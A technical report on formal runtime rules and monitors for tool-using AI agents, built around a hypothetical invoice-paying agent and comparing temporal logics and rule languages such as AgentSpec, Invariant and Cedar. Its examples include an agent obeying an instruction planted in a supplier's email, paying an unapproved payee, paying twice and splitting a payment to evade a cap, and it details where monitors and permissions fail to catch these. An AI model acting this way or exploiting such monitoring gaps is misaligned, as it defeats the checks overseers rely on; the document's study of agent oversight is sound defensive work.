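# Runtime behavioural rules for AI agents: how they are written, checked and shared between agents that use the same tools

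## Agents, trajectories and rules that must always hold

A runtime behavioural rule for an AI agent states something the agent must never do, precisely enough for a program to check the rule against a record of what the agent did. "Never pay anyone without approval" is a rough version of such a rule. To make it checkable, someone has to define what counts as a payment, what counts as approval, and whether approval of one payee covers another. The approach comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the field's defining task as monitoring the record of a running system against a formal specification. Runtime verification has only recently been applied to language models, and most research on checking agents is also recent. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) mapped 262 papers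 on the validation of agents and related systems, of which 209 date from 2025 or 2026.

### How an agent works and what its trajectory records

In this report, an agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. A language model alone only produces text. To let it act, a developer wraps it in a program that gives it a list of tools (ordinary functions with names and arguments) and runs the ones the model calls.

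*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), which introduces a language for writing rules about agents, describes one turn of an agent's loop. The model reads its context, meaning the task and whatever has happened so far, and produces some reasoning and a proposed tool call, made up of a tool's name and its arguments. The environment executes the call and returns a result. The program running the loop appends the result to the context, and the next turn begins. The loop normally ends when the model writes an answer without proposing another tool call. Until the environment executes a proposed call, such as a payment, the call is only text, and another program can still refuse it.

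A trajectory is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. Many papers call it a "trace". Elkoussy and Perez record each step as a tuple of tool name, arguments, result and position in the run. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, use a fuller record that includes the model's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action that took place and the environment's response. They mention software-repair runs of more than 40 steps, and long tasks whose trajectories exceed a hundred thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

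A rule therefore applies to events rather than to the raw record. An event is one entry of a trajectory, written in a simpler form that the rule can use, such as "payment to Acme of 400".

A hypothetical agent pays a company's invoices using three tools: read_inbox; request_approval, which asks a person to approve a payee and an amount; and send_money. The company's rule is "no payment unless a person has approved that payee and that amount earlier in the run". The three runs below are written as lists of events.

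| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | inbox reading | inbox reading | inbox reading |
| 2 | approval for Acme, 400 | approval for Acme, 400 | approval for Acme, 400 |
| 3 | payment to Acme, 400 | payment to Bolt, 400 | payment to Acme, 400 |
| 4 | | | payment to Acme, 400 |

Run 1 is what the company wants. In run 2, a person approved a payment to Acme, but the money went to Bolt. The model may have mixed up two invoices, or it may have followed text in an email from Bolt as if it were an instruction. The event list is the same either way. In run 3, two payments follow a single approval.

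### Behavioural invariants

A behavioural invariant is a condition that every trajectory of an agent must satisfy at every step. Write a trajectory as a sequence of events e₁, e₂, …, eₙ. The payment rule then reads:

*For every step i: if eᵢ is a payment to payee p of amount a, then there is an earlier step j < i at which eⱼ is a person's approval of p for a.*

Run 1 passes because the payment at step 3 was approved at step 2. Run 2 fails at step 3 because the payee is Bolt and the only approval on record is for Acme. Later steps cannot undo the violation, even if Bolt returns the money at step 9. The rule is a safety property, which means that every violation shows up in a finite part of the run. It is also history-dependent, because no one can tell whether "payment to Bolt, 400" is allowed without knowing what came before it.

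Run 3 also passes, because one approval earlier in the run matches both payments. The person who approved 400 for Acme presumably did not mean to approve 800, but the rule doesn't require a separate approval for each payment. If the company wants each approval to cover only one payment, it has to add that to the rule.

Programmers have long used the word "invariant" for a condition that must always hold, and the comparison with rules for agents is useful up to a point. For example, a program that manages bank accounts might have the invariant that no balance falls below zero. Its author writes the withdrawal function to refuse any sum larger than the balance, and takes the same care with every other function that changes a balance. Anyone can then check those functions one by one and argue, sometimes even prove, that the invariant holds. If a balance still falls below zero, the code contains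 a mistake.

An agent's developer writes the prompt and the tools, but a trained network picks the next call, usually with some randomness. Mirto and colleagues note that testers of conventional software can expect a repeated test to give the same or a predictably equivalent result. An agent, however, can take different trajectories from the same starting state. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, judges static verification of a whole system impractical at present if the system contains a large language model, and recommends runtime checks as a complement. Not everyone who deploys a model can retrain it, either. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) deals with military staff work, where models are bought as components and change when the vendor updates them.

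The name "invariant" is therefore slightly optimistic when applied to an agent. The bank program's invariant describes what its code does, while an agent's is a requirement that the agent may not always meet. Developers can enforce the requirement by putting ordinary code between the model and the tool to block every call that would violate it. The guarantee then depends on that code and on there being no way to bypass it.

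### What other safeguards make of run 2

Developers already have several ways of controlling agents' behaviour, which are easy to mistake for behavioural invariants. Run 2 separates them fairly well.

The easiest option is an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of every task. The company should paste its payment rule there word for word, since this will probably help most of the time. But the instruction only influences the model's output. In run 2 the model had the rule in context and still paid Bolt, and no alarm followed because a prompt instruction includes no check on whether the model obeyed it. Models are especially likely to break rules about order. When Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models tasks with a prescribed procedure, every model had its lowest pass rate on constraints on the overall sequence of tool calls.

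An access permission determines which tools an agent may call. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a typical version, in which each tool declares a minimum trust level and a gatekeeping program blocks calls from agents below that level, whatever the arguments. The invoice agent needs send_money for its work, so it has the permission, and the payment to Bolt goes through. A permission applies to one call at a time, but "a single tool call rarely violates anything" (*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*). A company could restrict the permission to known payees. That would block the payment if Bolt were unknown to the company, but not if Bolt were a regular supplier whose invoice nobody had approved yet.

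Controls that require a person's consent come closer, and they are common. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects. In 156 of them, an agent could cause effects over a network. Of those 156, 143 had some approval or authorization control and 102 had permission or policy controls. The study recorded whether these mechanisms exist, not whether they work. If the confirmation prompt is part of send_money itself, the person sees "Bolt, 400" and can refuse. In the invoice agent, approval and payment are separate tools, and only the rule links them.

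Content classifiers, such as Llama Guard 3, are models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. They are useful against requests for malware or abuse. But a request to send 400 to a company called Bolt is routine for an invoice agent, and a classifier that reads only that request has no information that would justify flagging it. Schema checks, which test whether a call has the right form, would also pass it, because the recipient is a string and the amount is a number.

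A second language model acting as judge stands a better chance. Given the whole of run 2 and asked whether anything is wrong, a capable model may well point to the mismatch between Acme and Bolt. It might also catch the double payment in run 3, which the written rule lets through. A judge has an advantage here because nobody has to foresee the exact fault. However, its verdict can vary when it assesses the same run again. When Elkoussy and Perez used a judge to cross-check one of their rules, they had it assess each trajectory five times and averaged the answers. A program that compares two payees gives the same result every time, and when it is wrong, someone can find out why.

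Developers most often evaluate agents by testing the final answer. If the agent ends runs 1 and 2 with the same message, that it has paid the invoice, a test that checks only the message can't tell the runs apart. Elkoussy and Perez illustrate the problem with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. In one, the agent searched the files and read them; in the other, it called no retrieval tool at all, yet the answers were identical. Some benchmarks, such as τ-bench, also check the state in which the agent leaves the system. Such a test would catch run 2, provided the tester had specified beforehand that Acme should end up with 400 more. In production, there is no predefined final state to compare against. A final-state test would also miss the error if the agent paid Acme first and asked for approval afterwards, because the final state would look correct.

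### Checking after the run and before the call

A monitor is the program that reads a trajectory and reports whether a rule is broken. An offline check reads the trajectory after the run has ended. A live check reads a proposed tool call, together with the run so far, before the call executes. Both checks give the same result on run 2, but only the live check happens early enough for the monitor to stop the money from being sent.

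AgentLTL works in both modes with one set of constraints. Offline, it checks all of them against the finished trajectory. Live, it appends the proposed call to the steps so far, checks the result, and lets the call execute only if no enforceable constraint is definitely violated. Some constraints can't be judged until the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez give the example "Every opened file must eventually be closed", which can't be judged earlier because the agent might still close the file. The payment rule can be checked during the run because it depends only on earlier steps.

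There are two reasons to use the same rule in testing and production. The first is that separate versions drift apart, which Elkoussy and Perez give as a reason for their shared language. If the testing version compares payee and amount but the production version compares only the payee, an agent that pays Acme 4,000 on an approval for 400 fails in testing and passes in production. The second is that test results apply to production only if the company deploys the rule it tested. A company that has run its rule over a thousand old trajectories knows roughly how often that rule would have interrupted harmless work. Even with the same rule, these results carry over imperfectly, because the old recordings don't show what an agent would do after its payment was refused. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replays recorded runs specifically to exclude this kind of adaptation.

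Most developers who could do this already have the recordings. Commercial and open-source platforms routinely collect them, and *Agent System Operations* (2026) surveys more than half a dozen such tools. But in August 2026 Huo and colleagues reported that these records are usually kept separate from the test suite, so the checks developers make when they inspect a trajectory while debugging are "rarely encoded as automated, reusable assertions". For example, a developer might see the wrong payee in run 2 and adjust the prompt without adding a test that would catch the error if it happened again.

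Huo and colleagues give no figure for "rarely", and their position article argues for more work of this kind, but the word seems right, as other studies give the claim a fair amount of support. Dai and colleagues found conventional tests in 137 of their 157 projects and tests for prompt injection or similar attacks in 8. They describe tests of multi-step tool behaviour as much less systematic than conventional tests. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, found that over 70% of testing effort goes to the deterministic parts of agents and less than 5% to the part in which the model plans. Neither study specifically counted assertions over trajectories. There are also exceptions. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) presents a method for writing automated assertions over agent traces, though with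 only a qualitative evaluation, and the platform LangSmith offers regression tests on stored datasets, according to *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026).

### Many agents, one tool

So far the example has involved a single agent with its own private tools. That is becoming less typical because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets different agents discover and call the same tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). A server publishes each tool with a name and a description of the arguments it expects, and any compatible agent can request the list and call the tools on it. Before MCP, according to Son, a tool's author had to write a separate adapter for every agent framework. Now one server works for all of them, and in July the protocol's maintainers counted close to half a billion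 monthly downloads of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

In the example, the company's invoice agent, a travel-booking agent and an assistant bought from another vendor can all call send_money on the same server. If the payment rule exists only in the invoice agent's program, the other two can pay Bolt without being checked against it. The company can instead attach the rule to the tool, for instance at a gateway, which is a server that calls pass through between agents and tools.

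## What a rule can forbid

A monitor can apply only what a rule's notation can express, wherever the company attaches its payment rule. A simple notation can cap the size of a payment but can't compare it with an earlier approval. The best-known notation can require an earlier approval but can't require a separate one for each payment, which is needed in run 3. Logicians worked out most of these limits for ordinary programs long before language models could call tools.

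### Safety, liveness and the bad prefix

The payment rule is a safety property, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give a precise definition of the term. They treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. (If the program stops, they repeat its last state forever.) A safety property forbids some "bad thing" that nothing later can undo. In symbols, P is a safety property if

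*for every execution σ outside P there is a number i such that, for every continuation β, the sequence σᵢβ is also outside P.*

Here σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ, and σᵢβ for those states followed by β. In run 2, i is 3.

In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) call such a σᵢ a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so the shortest one is the informative one. In run 2, it consists of the first three events, and a live check would have to stop the third, the payment to Bolt. Kupferman and Vardi's example, "every message received was previously sent", is like the payment rule in that it requires an earlier event to match the current one. As a test, they note that any rule of the form "always φ" is a safety property if φ refers only to the present and the past.

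A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, such as "the agent eventually pays Acme". Alpern and Schneider define it as having no bad prefixes, meaning that however a run begins, some continuation would still satisfy it. An agent that has made no payment in a thousand events might still pay at the next one.

Many ordinary requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Pay each approved invoice exactly once" splits into "never pay it twice" and "eventually pay it". A monitor can detect a second payment when it happens, but it can never establish that a missing payment won't come later. An agent that reads the inbox and then does nothing will therefore have a record with no violations, even though it has paid no invoices.

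The agent literature uses the term "safety property" more loosely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a safety property of an agent's plan as any temporal logic formula about the plan. "The agent eventually pays Acme" would qualify.

### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

A live monitor sees only the beginning of a run. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that two verdicts, true and false, are misleading in this position, and they define three:

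- violated, if no continuation could satisfy the rule;
- satisfied, if every continuation would satisfy it;
- undecided, in all other cases.

Their example is a program that must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. A similar rule for the invoice agent is "no payment before the agent has read the inbox". The verdict starts as undecided, and a payment at step 1 would change it to violated. In all three runs the agent reads the inbox at step 1, so the verdict changes to satisfied and the monitor can stop checking this rule.

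The payment rule cannot be confirmed as satisfied while a run is in progress. After step 3 of run 1, the verdict is still undecided because the agent could pay Bolt at step 4. This is normal for a rule that a later event could always break, and a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the verdict was undecided would interrupt every run.

For some rules, a monitor can never reach a verdict other than "undecided". One example is "every approval is eventually followed by a payment", if runs may go on forever. An agent with an outstanding approval may still pay, and an agent that has just paid may obtain another approval and never act on it. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix of a run "ugly" if no further events can settle the verdict. Of 97 usable formulas in a public collection of specifications, they found 43 for which the monitor could only ever return "undecided" (a later passage of the same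 paper gives 44). A related paper by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, splits the undecided verdict into "possibly violating" and "possibly conforming", so that a monitor can at least distinguish a run with an outstanding approval from one without.

### What "eventually" means when runs end

An agent's run ends, so "eventually" means by the last event of the run. At that point, the rule "every approval is eventually followed by a payment of that amount to that payee" is definitely either satisfied or broken. Runs 1 and 3 satisfy it, but run 2 breaks it because Acme never received its 400.

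De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, studied temporal logic on finite runs and warn that it is less expressive than it looks. For example, on an endless run, the rule "the agent always eventually returns to the inbox" means that the agent reads the inbox infinitely often. On a finite run, the rule must also hold at the last event, and no later event remains to satisfy it, so the rule means only that the last event is an inbox reading. It does not require the agent to check its inbox regularly before then, even if its writer intended that.

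The finite reading suits work that has a natural end. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) applies it to business processes. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) gives an example in which reviewers must evaluate all their submissions by a deadline, and the deadline is the last point of the run.

Some tools instead extend the finite run into an endless one so that they can use existing software, and the verdict can then depend on how they extend it. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks agents' tool calls this way, adding a final state that lasts forever and in which no event occurs. No run extended like this satisfies "always eventually an inbox reading". If the last event were repeated forever, as Alpern and Schneider repeat a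 program's last state, every run that ends with an inbox reading would satisfy it. The payment rule gets the same verdict either way because it depends only on past events.

### Four classes of rule

The usual notation for such rules is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. LTL adds operators for time to the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). In the table below, φ and ψ stand for any conditions.

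| Symbol | Name | True at an event if |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always | φ is true at this event and every later one |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at this event or some later one |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ stays true until ψ becomes true, or φ stays true to the end |
| O φ | once | φ is true at this event or some earlier one |
| Y φ | yesterday | φ was true at the event just before |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ is true at this event or some earlier one, and φ has been true at every event after that |

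Four versions of a payment rule need progressively more expressive notation. In the formulas, pay(p, a) means a payment of amount a to payee p, and approved(p, a) means a person's approval of that payment. Without brackets, pay and approved mean any payment and any approval. ∀ means "for all". The verdicts are those at the end of each run, assuming a run takes a few minutes.

| Rule on | Formula | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
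|---|---|---|---|---|
| one call | G ∀p ∀a (pay(p, a) → a ≤ 1,000) | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| order | G (pay → O approved) | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| data | G ∀p ∀a (pay(p, a) → O approved(p, a)) | satisfied | violated at step 3 | satisfied |
| time | G ∀p ∀a (pay(p, a) → O≤24h approved(p, a)) | satisfied | violated at step 3 | satisfied |

A monitor can check a rule about a single call without a record of earlier calls. To enforce a cap of 1,000 on each payment, it compares the proposed amount with 1,000 and keeps no record of it. An agent can therefore get around the cap unintentionally by paying a bill of 1,200 in two halves.

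The order rule needs very little memory, since the monitor only has to record whether any approval has occurred. Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that turns any LTL formula into a finite-state machine, a program that stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Three states are enough for the order rule, one for each verdict. Run 2 shows the rule's weakness. The approval of Acme at step 2 moves the machine to "satisfied", where it stays, so the monitor stops checking one step before the money goes to Bolt. The machine's size is rarely an obstacle for rules of this kind. In the worst case it grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but for the 54 formulas in Bauer and colleagues' collection that a monitor could decide, the number of states was in the same range as the formula's length.

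Many tools for evaluating agents cannot express even rules about order. Fu and colleagues compared the rules that seven benchmarks and tools support directly. Six could express a condition on a single event, but only two, one of them their own, could express a condition on several events together. Developers of a new system have an interest in making it compare well, but the gap is large.

Run 2 fails only when the rule compares data across events. Plain LTL has fixed predicates, such as "approval of Acme for 400", but no variables such as p and a, so a company would have to write a separate formula for every payee and every amount that might appear on an invoice. First-order temporal logic removes this limit by adding variables and ∀, but the monitor then has to keep a list of every pair a person has approved so far, and this list has no fixed maximum size.

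Fu and colleagues' language has no variables, which limits the rules it can express. Its basic tests check whether a field equals a fixed value, whether a text contains a given string, and whether a field is present. It can express "a payment to Acme, and earlier an approval of Acme", because Acme is a fixed value in both places, but it can't express the same rule for any payee, with the payment and the approval required to match. It also has no direct way to write "at most 1,000".

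The time rule adds a limit to "once", so O≤24h φ means that φ was true at some event in the last 24 hours. Events then need timestamps. Bauer and colleagues use a timed version of LTL with two kinds of clock. The first measures the time since an event of a given type last occurred, and the second measures the time until the next one. A rule about the age of an approval needs only the first, since only the most recent approval counts. Their logic has no variables for payees, so the formula in the table combines two extensions of LTL.

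Deadlines also make some liveness rules easier to monitor. The rule "every approval is followed by a payment within 24 hours" has a bad prefix, which ends when 24 hours have passed without a payment. No event occurs at that moment, so the monitor needs its own timer. If it runs only when the agent calls a tool, it will detect the violation late.

### Run 3 and the counting problem

None of the four rules objects to run 3. The time rule would do so if the agent made its second payment two days later, but only by luck, since the fault has nothing to do with the age of the approval. What the company presumably wants is this:

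*At every step, for every payee p and amount a, the number of payments of a to p so far is no greater than the number of approvals of p for a so far.*

After step 3, run 3 has one approval and one payment. Step 4 adds a second payment without a second approval, so the run violates the rule and its first four events are a bad prefix. The rule is an ordinary safety property, and a programmer could check it in a few lines of code by keeping a counter for each pair, adding one for each approval and subtracting one for each payment.

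LTL can't express this rule, however, because every LTL formula corresponds to a finite-state machine, and no such machine can check the rule. Suppose a machine with ten states could. There are eleven possible histories with 0 to 10 approvals of Acme for 400, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state, for example those with 4 and 7 approvals. If the agent then makes seven payments, the machine gives the same verdict in both cases. That verdict is wrong in one of them, since seven payments are allowed after seven approvals but not after four. A machine with more states fails in the same way on longer histories.

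More powerful logics don't necessarily help. Linear dynamic logic adds regular expressions to temporal logic, and *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2025) states that it is strictly more expressive than LTL on finite runs. For instance, it can require an even number of payments. But its formulas still correspond to finite-state machines, so the same argument applies. The variables of the data rule don't solve the problem either. If every event in a run concerns Acme and 400, the variables can pick out only that pair, and the rule would still have to count the pair's approvals.

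There are ways around this. One is to demand a fresh approval since the last payment:

*G ∀p ∀a (pay(p, a) → Y (¬pay(p, a) S approved(p, a)))*

The formula allows a payment only if there was an earlier matching approval and no matching payment has been made since. Run 1 passes and run 3 fails at step 4, as it should. But suppose Acme sends two separate invoices for 400, a person approves both, and the agent then pays both. The formula rejects the second payment, although nothing is wrong with it. A company that rarely gets identical invoices could accept this. Another option is to set a maximum, such as five unused approvals per payee and amount, because a finite-state machine can count to five. The formula then becomes long, and it can't track a sixth unused approval.

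The best solution is probably to change the tools. If request_approval returned a unique approval number and send_money required one, the rule could be "every payment quotes the number of a matching approval, and no earlier payment quotes the same number". First-order temporal logic can express this without any counting:

*G ∀n ∀p ∀a (pay(n, p, a) → (O approved(n, p, a) ∧ ¬Y O used(n)))*

Here n is the approval number, and used(n) means "this event is a payment that quotes n". In run 3 the second payment would have to quote a number the first had already used. Two approvals followed by two payments would pass.

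### Absence, precedence and response

Most people who need a rule would rather not work out formulas like these from scratch. In 1999 Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published a set of recurring patterns drawn from a large survey of real specifications. The 97 formulas that Bauer and colleagues tested come from this collection. DECLARE, a 2007 language for business processes, provides similar templates, in which a rule writer picks a pattern and fills in the names of the activities. Patrizi's lecture slides, *Reasoning Agents*, list many of these templates with their formulas.

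The simplest pattern is absence, G ¬b, which means that b never happens. The cap of 1,000 is an absence rule, with "a payment above 1,000" as b. Often the ban applies only after some other event. DECLARE's "negative succession", G (a → ¬F b), forbids b once a has occurred. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives an example from computer security in which a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A company could similarly forbid payments after reading the inbox, to guard against malicious emails. But all three runs begin by reading the inbox, so this rule would forbid them all, including run 1, and the agent could never pay an invoice that arrived by email.

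Precedence, written ¬b W a, means that b can't happen until a has happened. If a is an approval and b is a payment, this is the order rule in another form. Dantas and colleagues mention a rule with the same pattern, that authentication must come before data access.

Response, G (a → F b), means that every a is eventually followed by b. It is easy to confuse with precedence because "approval, then payment" describes both. But the response rule "every approval is followed by a payment" doesn't restrict payments, so an agent that pays Bolt 400 without ever asking for approval complies. The company needs precedence to prevent unapproved payments, and response to make sure that approved payments are made. DECLARE also has a stricter variant, "alternate response", in which no second a may come between an a and the b that follows it. The invoice agent would then have to make a payment after each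 approval before obtaining the next.

### Rules about meaning, and rules that compare runs

Some rules fall outside the four classes because they depend on what a text means. Suppose that the company forbids its agent to put pressure on the person who approves payments. This is easy to write in temporal logic as an absence rule, with "a message that puts pressure on the approver" as b. The difficulty is in deciding whether a message fits that description. A search for the word "urgent" would miss "Acme will cut us off tonight unless this goes through" and would wrongly flag "nothing urgent today". The string tests in Fu and colleagues' language could do no better. However, their system works out whether each basic test is true before it applies the logic, and the logic uses only the answers. A system designed this way could get the answer from a language model that classifies messages, and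 the rule would then be as reliable as that classifier.

Other requirements concern how runs relate to each other, so no single run can violate them. Clarkson and Schneider call these hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. Their main example is noninterference, a secrecy policy under which removing commands issued by users with high clearance must not change what users with low clearance observe.

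Run 2 raises a question of the same form, since its event list doesn't show whether the agent obeyed an instruction in Bolt's email. The company might want the rule "emails from outside must not influence whom the agent pays, except through a person's approval". To test it, someone has to compare run 2 with another run in which the inbox and the approvals are the same but the instruction is missing from Bolt's email. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extend LTL with variables that stand for whole runs, which allows a formula such as

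*∀π ∀π′ (G same_approvals(π, π′) → G same_payments(π, π′))*

where π and π′ are any two runs that differ only in the text of outside emails. If the agent were deterministic, one pair of runs with different payments would be enough to show a violation. The original definition of noninterference assumes a deterministic system, but two runs of an agent can differ by chance. A tester would have to repeat both versions many times and compare how often Bolt gets the money.

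A rule that covers several runs can sometimes be checked as an ordinary safety property rather than a hyperproperty. For example, if the rule is "No more than 5,000 in payments per day, over all runs", the company can join the day's trajectories into a single record, ordered by time, and check the total there.

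## Languages for writing the rules

To use the payment rule, a company has to write it in a language that an existing monitor can run. Some languages, such as AgentLTL, are close to temporal logic. Many others look more like configuration files or short programs, and they differ a lot in how they treat earlier events.

Whatever the language, the rule has to check the result of request_approval, because the call only asks for approval and the person's answer arrives in the result. A rule that checked only for the call would let the agent pay Acme after the person had refused. Suppose that request_approval returns a record with three fields: the payee, the amount and a decision, which is either "approved" or "refused".

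### A check attached to an action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduce a small language in which each rule belongs to one kind of event. In AgentSpec, the payment rule could look like this:

```
rule @approved_payments_only
trigger send_money
check !has_matching_approval
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger names the event that starts the check. The check lists one or more predicates, and the exclamation mark means "not". If all the predicates are true, the monitor carries out whatever follows "enforce". Here, the monitor looks for a matching approval just before send_money executes and ends the run if there is none.

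The grammar is small. A trigger can be an action, a change in the agent's surroundings, the end of the task, or an event defined for a particular field, such as "pedestrian detected" for a car. The grammar has no "or", so an author who needs one writes two rules. Enforcement can mean stopping the run, asking the user, having the model reconsider, or running an action prepared in advance.

The five lines above do not refer to earlier events. The history is checked in has_matching_approval, a separate Python function that the author writes, which receives the user's request and the trajectory so far. If the function searches the trajectory for an approval with the same payee and amount, the monitor judges runs 1 and 2 correctly. If it also subtracts the payments already made, the monitor judges run 3 correctly too. If it only checks whether any approval exists, the monitor wrongly passes run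 2, even though the five lines are the same.

An AgentSpec rule can also work without the history. With "check True" and "enforce user_inspection", a person must confirm every payment just before it happens. That person would see Bolt's name in run 2 and a second 400 for Acme in run 3. In a similar example from Wang and colleagues, the user must confirm any transfer to someone outside the family. At the company, a person would have to deal with every payment twice, unless the company dropped request_approval.

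Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three settings. In the first, an agent writes and runs code. They took 750 risky instructions from RedCode-Exec, a test collection with 25 categories of risk, such as posting sensitive files online, and wrote 25 rules from the risk descriptions. They then counted how often the agent tried to run a program and how often a rule fired.

The paper reports that the rules intercepted more than 90% of the risky cases, but its counts for the 25 categories add up to 333 firings on 422 attempted programs, or 79%. The higher figure seems to exclude two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the requested fault, so the rules had nothing to catch. Without those two, the share is 91%. Wang and colleagues also inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of the 333 run because they could do no harm. The rules did worst on side-channel vulnerabilities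 (code that leaks secrets indirectly, for instance through its timing), firing on 3 of 25 programs. Every instruction in the trial was risky, so the trial didn't measure how often the rules fire on ordinary, harmless programming work.

The second setting, which does include harmless tasks, used SafeAgentBench, a collection of household robot tasks covering ten categories of hazard. Without rules, the agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with 12 rules it completed none. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell, but only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

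In the third setting, the self-driving system Apollo went through eight scenarios in which it had previously broken a traffic law or got stuck, and with the rules it complied every time. This result is less relevant to agents because Apollo is driving software rather than a language model that calls tools, and because the rules came from an earlier project on repairing its behaviour in such scenarios.

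Wang and colleagues don't name the models behind the code agent and the robot, though they do name OpenAI's o1, which wrote rules in a separate experiment. Since the paper dates from March 2025, the agents presumably used models from 2024 or early 2025, and a current model would probably refuse different instructions and write different code. The trials still show that someone who knows a risk in advance can usually write a rule that triggers when it arises. Evaluating the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average. The trials offer little evidence on rules such as the payment rule, since the rules printed in the paper concern only the current action.

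### Patterns over the whole run

Invariant Labs, a security company, built a language in which the rule itself can refer to several events. Invariant Labs' *Securing Agents with Rules* explains the basic idea, which is to describe a pattern of undesired behaviour and raise an error if the pattern occurs. The monitor reads the trajectory as a list of messages, tool calls and tool outputs, whose fields Invariant Labs' *Agents and Traces* sets out. An attempt at the payment rule might be:

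```
raise "Payee differs from an approved payee" if:
    (ok: ToolOutput) -> (pay: ToolCall)
    ok is tool:request_approval
    ok.content.decision == "approved"
    pay is tool:send_money
    ok.content.payee != pay.function.arguments.payee
```

The arrow means "followed later by". The monitor looks for a tool output and a later tool call that together meet all the conditions. In run 2, it finds the approval of Acme followed by the payment to Bolt and raises the error. It finds no such pair in runs 1 and 3.

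This rule gives the correct result for runs 1 and 2, but it is not the payment rule, and the company shouldn't use it. If a person approves both Acme and Bolt and the agent pays both, the approval of Acme and the payment to Bolt form a forbidden pair, so the monitor reports an error for a legitimate payment. If the agent pays Bolt without asking anyone, there is no approval to complete a forbidden pair, so the monitor reports no error.

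This is because the payment rule forbids a payment when an approval is missing, whereas these patterns describe events that are present. The documentation shows no operator for stating that an event has not happened earlier. Developers can add their own checking functions, so the company could probably write one that searches the run for an approval. The difficult part of the rule would then be ordinary code, as in AgentSpec.

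For run 3, the company can use the "count" condition that Invariant Labs' *Loop Detection* describes for agents that get stuck repeating a call. The company can then forbid "an approval followed by at least two payments", which matches run 3. But this rule also matches an acceptable run in which the agent gets an approval, pays, gets another approval and pays again, because two payments follow the first approval. To tell the two runs apart, a rule must compare the number of payments with the number of approvals, which a fixed limit can't do.

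Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules* calls the arrow the "flow operator" and presents it as a way to stop leaks of sensitive data, but the arrow only establishes the order of the calls. An older guide, Invariant Labs' *Invariant Security Analyzer*, says more exactly that data from the first call "can flow" into the second. Anything in the model's context might have influenced the second call, but the arrow doesn't show whether it did.

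One rule in the documentation forbids an agent to open a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) or add a comment after a message containing an API key, which works like a password for software. The monitor would raise an error even if the pull request corrected a spelling mistake and didn't contain the key. Some companies will accept that to protect their keys. For the invoice agent, however, a rule against reading the inbox and then making a payment would again forbid all three runs. The company could instead look for copied data, such as an account number that appears in both an email and the payment, but that would also match run 1, because a genuine invoice contains the account number to pay.

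The language's future is uncertain. Snyk (2025), a software security company, announced in June 2025 that it had acquired Invariant Labs. The open-source package, Invariant Labs' *Invariant Guardrails*, remains available at version 0.3.5. MeshKore's *invariant* (2026), an entry in a software directory, dates the project's last activity to 12 January 2026. A company can still use the language, but updates may be infrequent.

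### Permission for a single request

Cedar comes from a different tradition, that of access control. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why Amazon's cloud business uses this open-source language to decide on agents' tool calls at its gateway. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids a request, which has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource that the action concerns, and the context, which holds any other facts about the request. The payment rule could read:

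```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"send_money",
  resource
)
when {
  context.approvals.contains(
    {"payee": context.input.payee, "amount": context.input.amount})
};
```

The monitor evaluates this policy for each proposed call. It refuses any request that no policy permits, and a "forbid" that applies overrides every "permit". If the author of a Cedar policy forgets a tool, the agent therefore can't use it, and someone will soon report the omission. Forgetting a case has the opposite effect in the first two languages. In AgentSpec, for example, the agent can use a forgotten tool freely.

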